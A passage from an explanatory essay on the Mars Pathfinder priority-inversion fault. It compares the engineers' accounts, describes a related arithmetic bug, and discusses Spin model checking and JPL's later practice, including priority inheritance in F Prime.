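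That is a convincing reason to put the landing software first, since a reset on the surface lost part of a day and a failed landing would have ended the mission. It is a weaker reason to accept an unexplained fault. Until engineers know the cause, they know only the effects they have already seen, and they can't predict how often the fault will return under a heavier load. One of the safeguards Reeves lists, the ability to resume an interrupted activity, was also not in use when the resets began, so they did more damage than the design required. Built-in recovery can justify postponing the search for a cause if, as with Pathfinder, the system can survive repeated failures and engineers can still repair it later.

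### A different bug that appeared once

The same team did track down another failure that it saw only once. David Cummings, who had built the trace/log facility, described it in *Haven’t found that software glitch, Toyota?*, a 2010 newspaper article about sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. Toyota's chief engineer had testified that extensive testing had found no fault in the cars' electronics, and Cummings used the Pathfinder bug to argue that such tests prove little.

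Steve Stolper, a programmer on the team, had written a simple calculation that always gives an even number on a working computer, but he made the software check the result anyway. The check failed once during testing and never again in many thousands, perhaps millions, of repetitions. Stolper's code was correct. The engineers guessed that an interrupt, a hardware signal such as a timer going off, had arrived in the middle of the calculation, and that the operating system had then lost track of a carry, the digit that an addition passes to the next column. They read the operating system's code, consulted the company that had written it, and found a bug of that kind.

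This bug involved faulty arithmetic, not a task waiting for a lock, and it was separate from the one that reset the lander on Mars. But it makes Jones's story of denial less plausible as a description of the team's general habits, and it shows that engineers can sometimes explain a failure they can't reproduce. The team had a better clue in this case because Stolper's check pointed to a single calculation, while a missed deadline could have had many causes.

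### Who left priority inheritance off?

Jones reports that priority inheritance was left off deliberately, because an engineer had reasoned that the bus task ran too often and was too time-critical to spend extra time on it. Jones calls this "exactly wrong", because correctness matters most in a task of that kind.

Reeves says that nobody at JPL made such a decision: "We just missed it." His team had turned on inheritance for mutexes that protected critical data elsewhere in the flight software. The mutex in select() had Wind River's default setting, which left inheritance off for speed.

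Reeves's version fits the design of the software better. VxWorks created that mutex itself, so JPL's programmers would not normally have chosen its setting, and where they did choose, they had used inheritance. The argument about speed that Jones reports resembles Wind River's reason for its default, and someone may have attributed it to JPL as the story spread. Reeves does accept some blame, saying that the team had probably made a wrong assumption about how select() and pipes worked. He believed in December 1997 that Wind River's own engineers were still debating whether inheritance should be on by default.

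### How the story spread

In his talk, Wilner called the researchers who had worked out the theory some of the "real heroes" of the episode. He remembered that they came from Carnegie Mellon University but not who they were. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky were all in the room. The program chair had them stand, and the audience cheered.

Jones sent his email on a Sunday. The next day Peter Langston forwarded it to a mailing list called Fun_People. By Tuesday it had gone through another list, and Dan Kohn of Teledesic was forwarding it again. The RISKS forum also published the email, and on 9 January 1998 Jones sent the forum Reeves's reply. A University of Washington course on operating systems posted that reply as a story about "why you should study hard in CSE 451".

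The case must appeal to teachers partly because it has clear practical lessons. Jones and Reeves both favor keeping diagnostic tools in flight software, and Reeves writes that his team could never have found the cause without them. Jones thought that JPL had left debugging features in by luck, which Reeves denies. Reeves also advises engineers who fly commercial software to make sure they know how it works, which was hard here because the setting in question was undocumented. Keith's account suggests testing tasks together under heavy load. This makes a rare fault more likely to appear, but the test must still produce the sequence of events that triggers it.

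### Searching every sequence with Spin

Model checking searches for such faults without relying on luck. An engineer describes the system as a set of processes, and a program called a model checker explores everything they could do. Glück and Holzmann explain the method using Spin, a model checker whose earliest direct predecessor dates from 1980. A state consists of how far each process has got and the value of every variable. Starting from the initial state, Spin tries each step that any process could take next, stores the resulting states, and repeats the procedure from each of them. The number of possible states is finite, so the search ends if given enough time and memory. If Spin reaches a state that breaks a rule the engineer has specified, it prints the steps that led there.

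Spin comes with a Pathfinder example. Rührup (2009), in *Exercise No. 6*, a problem sheet from the University of Freiburg, traces it to a paper Holzmann published in 1998. The copy in the Debian Linux distribution, *pathfinder.pml*, is 50 lines long. It has a high-priority process, a low-priority process and one mutex. Each process repeatedly marks itself as waiting, takes the mutex when it is free, marks itself as running, then releases the mutex and becomes idle. To represent their priorities, the model lets the high-priority process take a step at any time, but the low-priority process can take one only while the high-priority process is idle.

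So each process can be at any one of four points in its loop, which gives 16 combinations. In four of them both processes would hold the mutex, which is impossible. The other 12 are the reachable states mentioned in the file's comments, and two of those are deadlocks.

| | High idle | High waiting | High has mutex, not yet marked running | High running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low idle** | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
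| **Low waiting** | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| **Low has mutex, not yet marked running** | Continues | Deadlock | Impossible | Impossible |
| **Low running** | Continues | Deadlock | Impossible | Impossible |

One deadlock takes only three steps to reach. The low process marks itself as waiting and takes the mutex, and then the high process marks itself as waiting. The high process can't continue because the low process has the mutex, and the low process can't release it because the high process is no longer idle. The other deadlock is the same except that the low process marks itself as running before the high process starts.

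According to its comments, the model explains the cause of the resets on Mars, but it does so only loosely. In the model, the waiting high-priority process itself keeps the low-priority one from running. With just these two tasks, VxWorks would have let the low-priority task run and release the mutex. On Mars, medium-priority tasks kept it from running, and the model has none. Those tasks would eventually have finished, so the lander's tasks were delayed rather than deadlocked. The model also reverses the direction of the data, sending it from the low-priority process to the high-priority one, as Jones's account does.

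A faithful model would need a medium-priority process that never uses the mutex, and a scheduler that runs the highest-priority process that isn't waiting. It would also need to represent the 125 ms cycle, so that Spin could check whether bc_dist always finishes before bc_sched starts. Without a deadline, Spin would find a fault only if the medium-priority work could go on forever. The engineer could then add priority inheritance to the model and see whether the fault disappeared.

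Some teachers have set part of this work as an exercise. In *Homework 3* (2002), from a University of Wisconsin course on software analysis, students had to explain the Pathfinder fault, model it for Spin, and then add priority inheritance so that the check succeeded. Rührup's students were given the two-process model and had to list its states and suggest a solution.

Cooperman and Quinson (2020) give a Pathfinder example for Sthread, a tool that checks compiled C and C++ programs directly, so students do not have to write a separate model. In their example, a medium-priority thread (task) delays the low-priority thread by taking a second lock that both need, whereas Pathfinder's medium-priority tasks delayed the low-priority task just by keeping the processor busy.

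It is unclear how widely universities still teach the case. The University at Buffalo used Jones's email as a course handout in fall 2015. Outside universities, *Understanding Priority Inversion and Priority Inheritance Locks*, a March 2026 article in the programming newsletter How Tech, cited Pathfinder in its opening paragraph.

### Checking flight software since Pathfinder

Glück of JPL and Holzmann, then at Bell Labs, tried Spin on flight software from Deep Space One, another NASA mission. They began with a known defect in which a command to purge stored data packets sometimes had no effect. The module had about 5,200 lines of C code, and Spin found the cause in seconds. The command could get lost when a message buffer was full. Spin also found that a steady stream of high-priority messages could postpone the purge forever. In another module, it found that the software could reject a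 command to restart a sequence of operations if it had not yet carried out an earlier command to stop that sequence.

These are good results for a first trial, though a known defect is easier to find than an unknown one. The same setup would probably have missed the Pathfinder fault. Spin could not run VxWorks, so Glück and Holzmann replaced its functions with simple substitutes that returned random responses such as "success" or "failure". A substitute for select() would not have contained the mutex.

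*Mars code*, an article about the software of the Mars Science Laboratory, reports that JPL later used model checking to look for concurrency faults (faults in how tasks interact) in the most critical parts of that mission's code. Automated tools also checked the code against a short set of programming rules and helped with code reviews. Groce, Havelund and colleagues, several of them from JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software, found that test engineers readily adopted methods less strict than formal proof.

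NASA's current software engineering handbook (2026) also recommends static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. One purpose is to find race conditions, which are faults where the result depends on which task reaches shared data first. Checking for race conditions would not have been enough to catch Pathfinder's fault, because its tasks were locking their shared data correctly.

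Formal proof may also be getting easier. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) describes model checking as traditionally giving roughly 80 percent of the confidence of a full proof for 20 percent of the effort. It says that rapid advances in automated theorem proving in the summer of 2026 may have ended that advantage. To catch a fault like Pathfinder's, engineers would still have to include the operating system's locks and the deadline in the proof.

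The clearest public evidence of JPL's current practice is the code it publishes, which includes F Prime, a framework for building flight software. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026), a study of satellite software, examines a current version. F Prime programs consist of components that communicate through defined connections, often by placing requests in a queue. This reduces the need for programmers to manage locks, but the queues also need protection, and Pathfinder's fault arose in a messaging service of that kind.

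NASA JPL's *Mutex.cpp*, the F Prime code that creates mutexes on Linux and similar systems, now turns on priority inheritance, which Wind River's default left off. In *PThread Priority Inheritance*, an online discussion among F Prime users, Peet asked whether the feature could safely be removed on a lightly loaded system. Someone, apparently one of the developers, replied by explaining priority inversion and added that "we always enable it in our code". The published code does not show how JPL tests the timing of a particular mission, and its setting applies only to mutexes that F Prime creates. A mutex inside an operating system service, like the one in select(), would still have whatever setting its supplier had chosen.
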